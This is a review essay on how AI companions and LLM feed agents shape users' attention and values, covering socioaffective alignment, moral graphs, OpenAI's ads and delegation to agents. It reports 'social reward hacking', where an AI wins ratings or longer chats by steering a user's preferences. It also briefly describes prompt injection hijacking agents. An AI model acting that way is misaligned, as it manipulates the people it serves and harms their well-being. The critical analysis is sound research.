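Kirk and colleagues argue that a long relationship with an AI changes a user's goals and how the user judges the AI. Developers usually treat those goals as fixed and try to make a system serve them. Kirk and colleagues want designers to account for the mutual influence between user and AI, an aim they call *socioaffective alignment*. The corresponding failure is *social reward hacking*, in which an AI uses social cues to shape what a person wants and perceives, gaining longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the person's long-term well-being.

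If a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user that a friend who has gone quiet is selfish, the user may see less of that friend, come to prefer the chatbot's company and rate it more highly. Every measure based on approval would improve, even if no one intended this. Kirk and colleagues think social reward hacking may be most worrying when neither side intends it, because there is no attacker to look for.

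They set out three dilemmas:

- Should the AI give people what they want now, or challenge them when that would help them later?
- How can people's choices remain their own when the AI helps to form their preferences?
- How should people balance the comfort of an AI companion against their need for other people, who get tired and disagree?

These correspond to competence, autonomy and relatedness, the same three needs behind the attention heuristics for interfaces. An AI companion can satisfy each need shallowly. For example, it may relieve loneliness but also leave someone less able to deal with conflict. Possible remedies include deliberate friction, such as nudging people to try a task before the AI helps, and warnings that point out patterns users would reject if they noticed them.

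This comes closer than most work on chatbots to treating the user as a moral subject, because it addresses how the relationship changes the user as a person. It is a research agenda, though, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge how hard it is to distinguish a legitimate change of mind from undue influence. As with feeds, what users would endorse on reflection is a poor standard once the system has shaped their reflection. The warnings would also require software to monitor users' psychology in intimate conversations, and people have reason to ask what else the company might do with the results.

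### Values as ways of paying attention

A chatbot meant to serve someone's values needs a way to represent them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) criticises the two usual ways. Preferences record what people choose but not why, so a value, an addiction and social pressure can all look the same. Written principles such as "be helpful" are too vague. When a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful could mean providing them, refusing to, or explaining the ideas. Feeds that users steer with written instructions have the same problem.

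Their alternative is a "thick" model of value, which limits what can count as a value and records how values support one another. It leaves open which values people should hold. In one version, a value is a policy of attention, meaning what someone looks for when making a choice that matters to them, as long as it isn't merely a means to something else. If a user asks for help with healthy living, an assistant built this way would find out whether they care about the joy of moving or about living as long as possible.

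Edelman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Oliver Klingefjord and others tried this on the divisive question of how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed people about what they would attend to when advising her. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to talk about whether she could consult mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged which values it would be wiser to follow in that situation, and the researchers combined their judgements in a "moral graph". In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

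The method requires more from a person than a survey would. Someone who enjoys ridicule on a feed would have to say what they attend to while laughing, and might find it is the wit or the company of others who get the joke. Either answer could lead to a different feed. Comparing which values are wiser also gives the person a way to criticise their own tastes.

But the interview is less neutral than it seems. A devout participant might say that obeying scripture was the value, and that recasting it as a chance to talk to mentors missed the point. Whoever decides what counts as a slogan has considerable influence over the result. Edelman and colleagues concede that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

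### An agent that reads for its user

Schuster and Lazar's proposed filter would select from what a platform offers. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents*, go further and propose an *agent*, a language model that can use other software and take several steps without supervision. The agent would search the open web itself and build a feed on terms the user has stated.

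Such an agent needs four parts:

- a description of the user's preferences and any wider social values, which the user can read and correct
- a record of what it has already shown, so it can notice when one subject is taking over
- a way to find new items
- a model that reasons about which items fit

If the friend posts her long essay on a small blog, a user who has told the agent to put close friends first would see it even if no platform recommended it. Like the filter, the agent could explain its choices and would not need records of other people's behaviour, so a small company or research group could run one.

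Lazar and colleagues hope to restore *attentional agency*, which means directing one's attention deliberately and for reasons. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) earlier called AI agents that serve this purpose "Attention Guardians" and predicted that large platforms would stop them from browsing on users' behalf. The agents might therefore work best on open networks such as Mastodon.

Lazar and colleagues respond to several objections. They expect the cost of running language models to keep falling. They think fears of "filter bubbles" are exaggerated, because most people don't restrict themselves to views they like, though they already can. They say there is "no easy solution" to the effort of instructing an agent, and they concede that a model's stated reasoning may not be perfectly faithful to how it reached its choice. That weakens the main advantage over a ranking score, because a user who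 corrects a misleading explanation may be correcting the wrong thing.

They argue for building such systems but report no trial of one. Their argument also depends on who owns the agent, because an agent that a large company controls would know its user's values in detail and could serve the company's interests rather than the user's.

### What companies say they optimise

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) rejects the goal of holding attention and says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says that when someone asks whether to break up with a partner, ChatGPT should help them think it through without giving an answer. The company calls this "guiding—not deciding", which is close to what a designer who regarded users as moral subjects would want.

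OpenAI also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. This is retention, the measure feed companies rely on, and it also counts people who return to a companion because they cannot bring themselves to leave it. In the same statement, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The reminders include a button to keep chatting, so they resemble the screen-time prompts that users of other apps easily dismiss.

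OpenAI has since begun to sell advertisements. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported at the end of August that the advertisements were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, less than 200 days after their launch. OpenAI had more than a billion weekly users, so this was less than a dollar a year per user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by 21 October more than 100,000 advertisers had used the system, which covered 89 countries.

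*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation and then runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" that people can talk to after they click an advertisement. A user could then move, within the same app, from an assistant meant to serve them to one that a seller pays for.

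OpenAI now has a commercial reason to let advertisers influence ChatGPT's ordinary answers and to prolong conversations to show more advertisements, though nothing above shows that it does either. It may have less reason than a video platform to want long sessions, since a person comparing two mattresses is probably worth more to an advertiser than one who chats all night. The company would then be tempted to steer conversations towards purchases, which a limit on time spent would not prevent.

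### Which choices should people hand over?

*Who Are We Recommending To?*, by five Spotify employees (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman et al., 2026), offers a test of when an agent can safely choose for someone. It considers whether the person can state their preferences in advance, whether software can check the result, and how serious a mistake would be. Reordering printer paper passes on all three criteria. Choosing a honeymoon or a sister's birthday present does not, because people often discover what they want only by looking at the options. For a morning briefing on policy, an agent could draw up a shortlist and let the reader choose from it.

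The three criteria are a sensible guide to when an agent is likely to choose badly, but they leave out what choosing does for the person who chooses. If an agent knew the sister so well that its present always delighted her, the criteria would favour handing over the task, yet thinking about what she would like is part of caring about her. And if moral attention is a skill, as Schuster and Lazar argue, someone who stops doing this may get worse at it.

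The friend's essay raises the same problem. An agent could find it, summarise it in two lines and draft a warm reply. The user would save twenty minutes and the friend would get her answer, but no person would have read what she wrote. Lazar and colleagues discuss a related worry, that a network full of agents could become a "ghost town", and reply that designers can decide when to let people deal with each other directly.

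They can, and much depends on which tasks the agent takes over. An agent that removes spam and repetitive quarrels makes few judgements that anyone needs to practise, and the user could spend the time saved on the friend. The agent could then deliver her essay whole, with no summary or suggested reply. But a user in a hurry will often prefer the summary, so a company that trains its agent on user approval would probably end up supplying one. Neither proposal comes with evidence on whether people who use such agents become more or less attentive to others.

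### Selling to the agent

If AI agents choose products for people, sellers will try to influence the agents. Abdollahpouri and colleagues describe an "agent attention economy", in which businesses compete to be selected by software rather than clicked on by people. Agents don't get bored or tempted by thumbnails, so some existing tricks will stop working. Sellers could instead inflate the product data that agents read, or publish synthetic articles to sway a model's reasoning.

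Attackers could also use *prompt injection*, which hides instructions in a web page so that a model reading the page obeys them. Lazar and colleagues say that no current language-model system is immune, and that a hijacked agent could act in its user's name with access to a detailed description of that user. The researchers consider the threat serious but not clearly worse than what platforms do now.

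Paid influence may be harder to notice than an attack. People can see the label on a sponsored post, but when payment affects a figure in a table that only software reads, the user sees only the final choice. Abdollahpouri and colleagues call for ways to disclose and audit such payments. An agent might have to list which of its suggestions came from sellers who had paid.

Edelman and colleagues propose that an intermediary acting for thousands of users negotiate with an assistant's maker and pay it according to how much the assistant had helped those users, judged by their own values. The company would then earn nothing from merely prolonging a conversation. But it would have a strong motive to make its users look as if they were flourishing. Edelman and colleagues leave some questions open, including how to measure flourishing in a way that resists such manipulation.
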